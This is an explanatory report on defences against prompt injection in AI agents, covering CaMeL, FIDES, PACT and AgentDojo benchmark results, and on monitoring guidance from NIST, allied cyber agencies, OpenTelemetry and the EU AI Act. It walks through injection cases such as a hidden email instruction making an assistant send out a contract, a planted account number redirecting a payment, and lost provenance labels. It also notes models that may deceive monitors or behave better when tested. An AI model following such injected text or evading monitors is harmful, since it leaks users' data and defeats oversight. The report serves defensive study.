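1. A privileged model receives Ines's request but none of her email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, which fetches the supplier's latest email, extracts the delivery date and sends it to the warehouse.
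2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model cannot see it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date.
4. The interpreter tags the date as coming from an outside email. Such tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, can also record who may read a value.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy requires only a trusted recipient, the message goes out, because the warehouse's address did not come from the email.

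An instruction in the email to forward the price file might corrupt the quarantined model's output. But that model cannot call tools, and the program contains no step that forwards a file.

The tags correct a weakness in the 2023 proposal. Suppose Ines asks the assistant to send the date to the haulier named in the email. The program has to take an address from the email, where an attacker could have put it. With two models but no tags, the assistant would send the message anyway. CaMeL's interpreter can detect from the tag that the address came from an untrusted source and prompt Ines to approve it.

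### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

CaMeL completes its program before the assistant reads anything. In FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, the agent's planner chooses one action at a time, so it can respond to what the agent finds.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with that of the planner's context. If adding the result would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and the software substitutes the stored result for the name when the tool runs. This keeps the context trusted, so the planner can still take consequential actions.

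Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the email says. If Ines asks for a calendar entry only if the supplier wants a meeting, the planner has to know whether the supplier wants one. FIDES can send that question to a quarantined model that may answer only yes or no, and then show the planner the answer. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a company could let it influence the calendar, although an attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting.

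The planner can also open a variable and read the whole text. Its context then becomes untrusted, and later consequential calls fail unless another rule or a person allows them.

### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used test set with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace messaging) accounts. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack, in tests by Costa and colleagues. The average weights the four environments equally.

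| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Against the undefended agent, 152 injections succeeded, and none succeeded against the agents with label checks. These counts leave out cases the researchers thought AgentDojo had misclassified. Without the checks, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and acting on its contents.

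The paper's main result is that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner that also had label checks. Its completion rate was, however, 34 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage over the basic planner with checks rose to 16 points.

CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o are similar. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists them beside its own undefended baseline. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks and the undefended agent completed 83.0%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, while 57.7% succeeded against the undefended agent. CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. In a separate run in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded either, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. That run connected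 CaMeL's released code to the test through an adapter, which may have contributed to the lower completion rate.

Kolluri and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair to label-based designs because the tests let the undefended agent act freely, whereas commercial agents usually ask a person before doing anything consequential. They therefore counted the approvals each agent would need. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES but also tells the planner the policies, so that the planner can look for a permitted way to do the task. The results are for OpenAI's o3-mini.

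| Agent | Approvals needed over the test set | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

When approvals were available, the first three agents completed similar shares of the tasks. Labels would therefore add both convenience and security for a company whose staff must already approve every message and payment. A company that would otherwise let the assistant act unsupervised would see far fewer tasks completed.

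AgentDojo is an easy test in some respects. Xiang and colleagues point out that only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or policy, which favours a design that fixes its plan in advance. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped every attack in it with a simple filter, a language model that deletes suspicious instructions from tool results, and their agent still completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. The filter is the better choice on these figures, but AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt, and adaptive attackers have defeated many published filters. Under a label-based defence, rewording an email does not change its label, so the attacker has to find a mistake in the labels, the policies or the code that applies them.

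### Checking individual arguments

Several designs from 2026 try to block less legitimate work. PACT, by Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, assigns a role to each argument of a tool call. A web page may supply the body of an email, which is content, but not the recipient, which determines where the assistant uses its authority. Each value *v* carries a set of sources *O* and a trust level *τ*. Combined values keep all their sources and take the lowest trust level. Argument *i* passes the basic check if

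$$\tau(v_i)\ge\tau_i^{\min}\quad\text{and}\quad O(v_i)\cap F_i=\varnothing$$

where *F* is the set of sources forbidden for that argument. On the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every AgentDojo attack and completed between 38.1% and 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 points more than CaMeL.

Fan and colleagues describe FIDES and CaMeL as judging whole calls, which overstates how much they differ from PACT. Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message, and Willison's example of a CaMeL policy also checks the recipient. PACT's contribution is to apply such checks systematically and draft them automatically from the tools' descriptions.

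Even a call whose arguments are all trusted can be harmful if a stranger's text caused it. For example, an email might lead an assistant to pay a genuine invoice twice. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore requires separate authority for the call itself, which also covers whether the assistant may repeat it.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how long an injected instruction stays in the context. In four-step tasks without a defence, an instruction injected in the first tool result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for one in the third, probably because the model reread the earlier one at every later step. The AGENTSYS system gives each tool result to a separate worker agent, which returns only values in a fixed format. It completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, about as many as the undefended agent, while 0.78% of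 attacks succeeded. A company would have to decide whether the extra completed tasks justify accepting those few successful attacks.

### Protecting private records from ordinary requests

Someone who corresponds with an assistant may obtain private information by asking for it in a misleading way, without hiding an instruction anywhere. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which protects against this by labeling each sensitive record with its owner and checking every attempt to write or share data. The check runs outside the model, so it still applies when someone persuades the model that a request is harmless.

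FlowSeal cut the share of private items leaked in one type of attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, no tested attack leaked more than 3.3%. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. It still relies on a language model in one step, to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record in different wording. FlowSeal does not show that model the conversation, so the person asking cannot argue with it directly.

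### Writing policies and approving exceptions

Somebody has to decide which tools are consequential, who may read each record and which arguments need a trusted source. Willison reports that CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and he is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. The policies can also make an assistant less useful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

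Software can draft the policies, but not yet reliably. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's automatic method identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and its origin 77.4% of the time. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested another method on 150 arguments from six outside connectors. That method missed 25.9% of the arguments that can change who receives something or what the call affects, so those arguments did not get the strict check. A company should therefore have a person review at least the fields for recipients, file locations and payments.

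Exceptions also create approval fatigue, in which people who see constant permission requests start approving them without reading. PRUDENTIA reduces the number of requests by letting a user endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails Ines a list of ten chores, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. But a careless endorsement would also cover any chore an attacker had added. Kolluri and colleagues recommend that approval screens show where the data came from and how trustworthy it is, but they leave the design of these screens to future work.

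Some cases are hard even for an attentive person to judge. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads advice to install a software package that appears relevant to the task but is malicious. A label can show that the advice came from a stranger, but much of the good advice on the internet also comes from strangers, so the label alone isn't enough to identify bad advice.

### False text and trusted attackers

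Labeling data by its source does not check whether the data is true. If a forged email gives the delivery date as 19 May, CaMeL's quarantined model will extract that date, and the policy will let the assistant send it to the warehouse. Costa and colleagues note that an email could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

False content can also affect what the assistant does, within the limits of its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan has to cover many situations in advance, and a deceptive page can steer the agent into the wrong branch of the plan. Policies help less here, because the same click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without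 the restriction.

FIDES and CaMeL also assume that the user's message, the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so they don't cover several of the attacks in earlier sections. SearchLeak's instruction arrived as the user's own request, so it would have received a trusted label. The postmark-mcp tool added its hidden recipient after any check on the call would have run, and the Drift thief never used the assistant. FIDES also normally checks tool calls but not answers to the user, and EchoLeak's data left through an answer.

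### How labels get lost

Labels protect data only if every part of the system passes the labels on. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL's released code dropped labels at one step, and 23.1% of the study's attacks succeeded with CaMeL's normal policies on. Garby and colleagues try to rule out such mistakes with computer-checked proofs about the program that runs the agent. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

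Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that each used CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* If the first agent included outside text in its request to the second, the second treated the whole request as coming from its user. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent separately. None succeeded once the agents sent instructions and data through separate channels. Attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents in these tests, but a determined attacker could target it.

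A similar loss occurs when agents summarize long conversations. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Every summary took the position of a user message, so anything a stranger had written could reappear as if the user had written it.

Systems that work out an assistant's permissions from the user's request can fail when they rely on a summary instead of the user's own words. In one test, the user named a payee and later asked the agent to pay the rent, while a planted notice gave a different account number. Fei and colleagues found that permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did, while permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it. The summaries often flagged planted instructions as suspicious, but rarely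 flagged a plain account number.

The remedy is to authenticate each user message when it arrives and keep an unchanged copy that bypasses the summary. The agent still reads the summary, but the software that sets permissions receives only the user's messages. If a message is missing or altered, the software blocks all tool calls. An attacker can therefore stop the agent from working but cannot change what it is allowed to do. In 40 attacked runs with this remedy, no attacker action succeeded.

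### Blocked calls and label changes as monitoring signals

A successful defence can hide an attack from anyone who watches only the results. FIDES with label checks completed an average of 50.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.2% with one. When the software blocks a call, it notifies the planner, which can often finish the task another way. Ines might receive a correct summary of her mail and, unless somebody recorded the blocked call, never learn that one email was an attempt to obtain the price file.

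Santos-Grueiro counts the unauthorised calls a model proposes separately from those the software lets through. The first count measures how much pressure the assistant is under, and the second shows whether the defence failed. A sudden rise in blocked proposals after one sender's emails arrive would be worth investigating even if no unauthorised call got through. A low count of proposals is harder to interpret, because when CaMeL or FIDES keeps an email from the planner, an instruction in it may never lead to a proposed call.

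Blocked calls also have innocent causes. In the approval tests, FIDES needed 18.8 approvals over 97 tasks with no attacker present, or about one for every five tasks. At that rate, an assistant handling 1,000 tasks a day would trigger nearly 200 failed checks. Kolluri and colleagues found that agents which failed a task often repeated the same forbidden action, so a run of blocked calls may just mean the agent is stuck. The labels help to separate these cases.

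| Record | Possible attack | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Action rule blocks a call | The model followed an instruction in outside text | The user's task depended on that text |
| Secrecy rule blocks a call | Someone tried to obtain a private file | The list of permitted readers is out of date |
| Context changes from trusted to untrusted | Outside text may influence the next calls | The assistant read ordinary mail |
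| An argument has no known source | Someone forged or removed a record of origin | A new tool does not supply labels |
| A user endorses outside text | The user approved a planted instruction | The text came from a colleague |

A change of label alone is weak evidence of an attack, since it happens whenever the planner reads outside mail. It is stronger evidence if a request for a private file and a message to a new address follow. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) adds a measure of distance, the number of consecutive untrusted sources that led to a tool call's argument. An address from a supplier's email has a distance of one, and an address from a web page linked in that email has a distance of two. The system treats an argument with no identifiable source as hostile, which also alerts the operator to lost labels.

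Labels remain useful after the rules correctly allow a call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the tool, its arguments and their sources, the result, and every later step that used the result. If the supplier reports that the email with the 19 May date was a forgery, the company can trace the date to the warehouse message and anything else that relied on it.

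## How published guidance would organise whole-system monitoring

A company can trace a forged delivery date to the messages that relied on it only if it was already recording where its data came from. Deciding what to record is difficult because each attack leaves its best evidence in a different place. The hidden email copies appeared only in a mail service's log, while the use of stolen Drift tokens was visible in requests from unfamiliar network addresses. Government agencies and standards groups have begun to publish advice on which records to keep and who should keep them.

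### What NIST's workshops found

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at NIST collected the views of people who build, host, test and use AI through three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal staff, another 26 outside experts, and the largest 157 people. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into six kinds of monitoring. The last column of the table applies each kind to the earlier example in which a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction and the assistant sends the purchase contract to an outsider.

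| Kind of monitoring | Question | What the pump company would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Ines received the correct date |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Normal response times |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Ines was satisfied, since the answer did not mention the contract |
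| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Depends on what the company recorded |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | An audit might find the disclosure later |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Nothing |

Participants described obstacles to monitoring of any kind. Logs are scattered across separate machines and services, which makes them hard to collect and put in order. The correct answers needed to check the system's outputs are often late, expensive or missing. This is a problem for security as well as accuracy, because a company with few confirmed attacks on record can't measure how many its detectors miss.

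Participants also worried that reviewing logs would expose users' private information, and they did not agree on who should do the reviewing. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

The remarks in NIST's notes are opinions, so the number of remarks about a problem indicates how much it concerned the participants, but not how often it occurs.

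Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specific to security, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour. A model might cooperate when it is likely to be caught and pursue other goals otherwise. They discuss incident and vulnerability reporting separately, as a challenge for every kind of monitoring.

That leaves out most of what an operator would need to notice the attacks described so far. EchoLeak needed only a model that followed a stranger's instruction, not a deceptive one. The model that used postmark-mcp made the right tool call, and the Drift thief did not use a model. Incident reports help other companies after such an attack, but they don't help the first victim decide which record to check. Even the NIST definition of security monitoring is about measuring where a system is vulnerable, not finding an attack in progress.

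Timing may explain part of the gap, since the workshops ended before EchoLeak became public in June 2025. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that tools, cloud servers and users' interactions give attackers many ways to attack a system. Their report is a useful list of unsolved problems, but a company could not build a monitoring system from it.

### What to record, and what to compare it with

Six government agencies give more specific advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which covers systems in which a language model plans and acts through tools. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise operators to monitor "all agent operations, including internal processes, not just the inputs and outputs". One reason, according to *CISA Releases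 Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a May 2026 summary by the law firm Covington, is that connections between parts of a system can hide where a failure began.

The agencies illustrate this with a fictional purchasing agent that has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity, so a log that names only the account would not reveal the attack.

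Before choosing which records to keep, a company should list the attacks it expects. The agencies recommend two public catalogues, the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS, which describes techniques for attacking AI systems. They warn that such catalogues have concentrated on language models, so attacks specific to agents may be missing. The company should therefore add attacks involving the tools, accounts and suppliers in its own system.

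The next table applies the agencies' advice to the pump company. Their guide mentions poisoned training data but refers readers to a separate NSA publication for data security, so the first row uses the records that Banerjee and Aarne recommend. Some of the alerts come from the attacks in earlier sections.

| Part of the system | What to record | Expected baseline | What should raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
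| Training data | Source, collection time, hash and filtering history of each file | The approved version of the dataset | A hash changes without an approved edit, or one new source supplies many texts on a narrow topic |
| Context | Standing instructions, and the author and origin of each document and saved note | Approved instructions, known document stores and notes with a known source | The instructions change, or outside text and a confidential file precede an outgoing message |
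| Tools | Version, full description, arguments and result of each call | A list of approved tools and versions | An unlisted tool runs, a description changes, or the service's log disagrees with the call |
| Identities | Account and token behind each call, and every change in permissions | Registered agents with an owner and the least access they need | An unknown agent appears, an account gains access, or a token works from an unlisted address |
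| Outgoing traffic | Destination, amount and type of data, and the final recipient | The destinations each task requires | Private data goes to a new destination, or a message reaches someone the call did not name |

Most of these baselines are lists that a person has approved, not averages. If one email in a million went to the wrong address, a drift statistic would barely change, but a check against the list of permitted recipients would catch it. But the lists need maintenance. The agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated list may give an agent more access than intended. An overly strict list causes false alarms whenever the company gains a customer.

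The row for outgoing traffic is the hardest to fill. The agencies note that tools may operate outside the part of the system the operator monitors, which makes their actions hard to account for. The pump company can itself record where traffic goes first, but it may depend on a supplier to learn the final destination.

### Following one request through a trace

The records in the table are much more useful when an analyst can tell which ones come from the same request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for recording what software does, and it calls the record of one step a span. All spans for the same request carry the same trace identifier, and each span also records which step started it.

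OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes how to record a call to a model as a span, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for an agent's work. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that older tracing formats had standard records for web requests and database queries but none for starting an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the standing instructions and for each tool call's identifier, arguments and result. OpenTelemetry has moved the fields for an agent's name and identifier to a separate collection. The format for model calls is still in development, so a company that adopts it should expect changes.

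Suppose the assistant handles Ines's question about the May order and the supplier's email contains the hidden instruction. The trace might contain these steps, all with the same identifier:

| Step | Started by | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Ines | The question about the delivery date and the instruction to tell the warehouse |
| 2. Search | Step 1 | Identifiers and origins of two supplier emails, the purchase contract and an internal note |
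| 3. Model call | Step 1 | The context and two proposed messages |
| 4. Mail tool | Step 3 | A message to the warehouse with the date 12 May; sent |
| 5. Mail tool | Step 3 | A message to an unfamiliar outside address with the contract attached; sent |
| 6. Model call | Step 1 | The results of both messages and the answer that Ines reads |

The analyst can start from the alert about the new recipient in step 5 and follow the trace back to the model call in step 3, which lists everything the model had read. Ines asked for one message and the assistant sent two, so either the second instruction came from somewhere else or the model made a mistake. The analyst can read the four documents, find the hidden instruction in the email, and confirm its effect by rerunning the request without that email. The analyst could then search other traces for the same email to identify other employees whose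 assistants had read it.

Without the shared identifier, the analyst would have separate lists of searches, model calls and sent messages from hundreds of employees. Matching entries by time might work on a quiet night but would be unreliable during the working day.

The trace contains only what the operator chose to record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes it optional to record tool definitions, including their descriptions. A company that left this setting off would have no copy of the changed description that caused the WhatsApp attack. A trace also normally ends where another company's software begins, so the analyst needs a way to match tool calls with entries in the mail service's log, such as a message number that appears in both.

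An attack may also involve more than one request. For example, a link may plant a note that changes a later answer. The application could connect the requests by storing the first one's trace identifier with the note.

### Ten malicious calls among a million

A person or program still has to choose which traces to examine. As with injection classifiers, this is difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose the company's assistants make a million tool calls a month and ten of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones will raise, on average, 9.9 genuine alarms and about 10,000 false ones each month.

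If *m* is the share of calls that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{md}{md+(1-m)f}=\frac{0.00001\times 0.99}{0.00001\times 0.99+0.99999\times 0.01}\approx 0.00099$$

or about one in 1,000. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 834 hours, the full-time work of about five people.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because catching every malicious call would add only one genuine alarm every ten months. Reducing false alarms makes a much larger difference, as the table shows.

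| Method | Genuine alarms a month | False alarms a month | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all calls | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Check only the 20,000 calls that send data outside the company | 9.9 | 200 | 1 in 21 |
| Require two independent detectors to agree | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Check all calls with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 | 9.9 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The second method assumes that all ten malicious calls send data outside, so it would miss an attack that changed an internal record. The third assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both may flag a legitimate message to a new customer.

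A company might accept a lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms, because an attack often takes several calls and one alarm may be enough to expose it. If a detector catches only half of malicious calls and an attack requires four, the chance of catching at least one is 94%, assuming again that the misses are independent. Catching a later call helps little when the first one does the damage, as in the contract example.

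The rates of 99% and 1% are generous assumptions. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner did much worse on both, although it read tool descriptions rather than traces. The agencies' guide recommends detecting unusual behaviour but gives no error rates. At the NIST workshops, a participant asked whether anyone had assessed commercial monitoring tools.

A company that buys such a tool should therefore test it on its own traces. The company can measure false alarms during ordinary work, although any attack that went undetected in that period would be counted as ordinary work. It has to add simulated attacks to measure detection. Ten simulations are too few to establish a 99% detection rate, because a detector that misses one attack in ten on average would still catch all ten about 35% of the time.

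### Rules and anomaly scores

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest two ways to detect unusual behaviour: writing rules and comparing an agent with a baseline of its past behaviour. A rule might forbid the assistant from sending purchase contracts outside the company without Ines's approval. Comparison with a baseline might produce an anomaly score, which rises when the recipient, the time of day or the order of tool calls is unusual.

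Alerts from rules are easier to act on because they show which condition failed. Rules also work on the first day, before the company has any history to learn from. But somebody has to foresee the problem, and an attacker who stays within the rules will raise no alert. For example, a rule about purchase contracts would miss prices that the assistant copied from a contract into an ordinary email.

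An anomaly score could flag that email if the assistant rarely sends prices to that address. It might also flag a thief who counts every type of record in an account before exporting one, even though each query is permitted. However, the agencies point out that an agent may respond differently to identical requests because of randomness in the model or changes in its context. This makes the baseline for its normal behaviour noisy. They also warn that anomaly detection may miss someone using a trusted agent's identity. If an attacker acts slowly, their behaviour may even become part of the baseline.

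Rules suit boundaries that a company can state precisely, such as approved tools, permitted recipients and the addresses from which a token may be used, while anomaly scores are better for finding cases for people to examine. The agencies also suggest comparing what an agent reports with what other systems recorded. If the assistant tells Ines that it sent one message but the mail service recorded two, the company can see that something is wrong without any history or threshold.

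The choice also affects what should happen after an alert. The agencies allow for automatic pauses and for reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate paused every call it flagged, it would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate calls a month. Automatic pauses are reasonable for precise rules whose violation could cause serious harm, but most anomalies should go to a person first. Participants at the NIST workshops complained that companies often have no plan for handling the anomalies they detect. The company should decide in advance who receives each alert and whether that person may stop the agent.

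### Protecting the logs and testing the monitors

An attacker who can alter the logs can remove evidence of the attack. In another of the agencies' fictional examples, an update agent has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Firewall logs record network connections, so deleting them would remove evidence of what the employee did next.

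The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another. They also recommend separating logs from agents, so that agents cannot write to them, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. The separation must cover accounts as well as files. If the pump company's assistant uses an administrator account that can delete logs, storing them on another machine gives little protection.

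Independent records also help with the deceptive behaviour that concerned the NIST participants. A model could misreport its actions or behave better when it detects a test, but it has much less influence over the mail service's own record of each message. However, a model that infers it may be monitored might avoid the recorded action until it finds another route.

Some companies use a second language model to look for attacks in traces. The trace includes any text injected into the first model, so the second may be vulnerable to it too. The company should therefore not let the monitoring model change permissions or delete records, and should keep rules that do not depend on its judgement.

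In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which includes validating and securing monitors among ten voluntary practices. It also recommends testing control measures with both people and AI systems before use, and keeping AI testers away from critical systems they could harm. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but some practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

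These agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, for what most other sources call AI. Elsewhere the phrase usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but the document's definition of an SI agent requires only a generative model that can act through tools. The NIST centre that published the monitoring report in March under the name CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

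A month without alerts may mean that nobody attacked or that the monitor stopped working. The pump company could test its monitors by having an employee send a harmless marked file through the assistant to an outside test address. The test should show whether an alert appears and reaches the right person, and whether the trace contains enough information to find the cause. The company could also switch off one source of logs for an hour to see whether anyone notices.

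The October practices do not cover all the attacks such a test might simulate. They concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent, without instruction from anyone, takes significant actions that violate its operator's limits. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as instructed if it results from an attacker's prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor, so neither would be the primary cause of a control incident.

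This distinction helps the company decide what to repair. If the assistant sent the contract because of a hidden instruction, the company should look for the email that contained it and for other people who received that email. If nobody told the assistant to send the contract, the company should examine the model or its standing instructions. An analyst looking at the outgoing message doesn't yet know which happened and needs the same trace in either case, so the company should not keep separate monitoring systems for attacks and for misbehaving agents.

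### Privacy and cost

Storing complete traces in one place creates a new target, because they contain much of what an attacker would want to steal. The trace of Ines's request includes her email and the purchase contract, and other traces may contain medical details or passwords that employees typed by mistake. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even records without names can identify a person from the times and details of an agent's activities.

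The company can reduce this risk by handling the description of an event separately from its contents. For most requests, it might keep the trace identifier, document identifiers, tools, recipients and hashes for several months, and delete the full text sooner. It could keep the full text longer for payments, permission changes and messages that leave the company. Fewer people would need access to the text, and the company could log each time somebody read it.

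Deleting the text makes some investigations harder. Investigators can use a hash to confirm that a suspicious email is the one the assistant read, but they can't use it to recover what an email said if every copy is gone. The company should base the retention period partly on how long attacks take to discover. Salesforce's free logs, for example, were kept for only one day, which was too short to help victims of the Drift breach.

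The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents produce very large logs, with much repetition. If a full record of each tool call takes 100 kilobytes, a million calls a month would produce 100 gigabytes of logs, or 600 gigabytes over six months, which is inexpensive to store. Long documents could multiply that figure, but storing each document once and referring to it by its hash would avoid most of the repetition.

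Staff are likely to cost more than storage. Besides the 834 hours of reviewing alarms, somebody has to maintain the lists of tools and recipients and investigate the cases that matter. NIST's participants reported difficulty hiring people with the necessary knowledge. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as using a slightly less capable model because its behaviour is easier to monitor.

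Random sampling is a poor way to save money here, because a small sample would probably miss all ten malicious calls, just as it would miss a rare backdoor trigger. The company would do better to keep brief records of every call and full records of the calls that could do the most damage.

### Who sees which records

Several companies usually run parts of the same AI system, and none has every record. In this example, the pump company rents an assistant from a software supplier, which uses another company's model.

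| Company | What it can usually record | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The context it receives and the text the model returns | What a tool did with the model's proposal |
| Assistant's supplier | Searches, model calls, tool calls and its own accounts | Changes inside another company's tool |
| Mail service | The token, the recipients and the message | Ines's question and the documents behind the message |
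| Pump company | Its employees' accounts, documents and network traffic | Training data and intrusions at its suppliers |

Participants at the NIST workshops described the same problem. One said they could not see what outside applications would do with their organisation's data. Developers may not know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. When employees use AI through personal accounts or connect an outside agent to a work account, the company cannot see that activity at all.

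Sharing every log would solve some of this, but Rao and colleagues cite legal limits on sharing activity logs that contain personal data. Promises to business customers can also prevent sharing, and companies may have little incentive to share records that make them look careless. But the pump company needs only the supplier log entries that carry its trace identifiers, a list of the addresses the supplier uses, and prompt notice of any intrusion that could expose its tokens.

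The contract should therefore specify which company keeps each record, for how long, and how quickly it must respond to requests for that record. It should also say who can stop the assistant outside office hours. This matters because the company that notices an attack may not be able to end it. The pump company might see a contract being sent out but need the supplier to disable a faulty safeguard, while the mail service could revoke a token without knowing why someone had misused it.

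The agencies advise companies to manage AI security within their existing cyber security programme. This would also help with the division of work at the pump company, where the security team already handles access tokens and network logs, and the AI team understands model calls and retrieval. Neither team could explain the trace of Ines's request on its own.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries probably falls into neither group, but the duties could apply if the pump company used it to rank job applicants.

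The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. The pump company would normally be the deployer and its software supplier the provider. The table lists the main monitoring duties.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
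| Protect accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Provider | The same dates |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The same dates |
| Monitor use and report risks (Article 26) | Deployer | The same dates |
| Monitor the system after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Formally 2 August 2026, but it depends on a classification that starts on the later dates |

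The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted in July. According to the regulation, slow work on technical standards and national oversight made compliance harder than expected. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives the same dates for those duties in its annotated copies of the Act's *Article 12*, *Article 15* and *Article 26*.

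Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. For most systems, the article does not list the fields to record, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

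A provider must therefore decide whether to log retrieved documents, tool descriptions and access tokens. A log without them could still show when someone used the system and what it answered, but might not help identify the risk from a hidden instruction. OpenTelemetry's fields and the agencies' advice could guide that decision, although the Act requires neither.

The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19 and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the official summary of the deployer's duties, both state the six-month minimum. Data protection law can change the period in Article 19, so a provider cannot assume it may keep every trace in full for six months.

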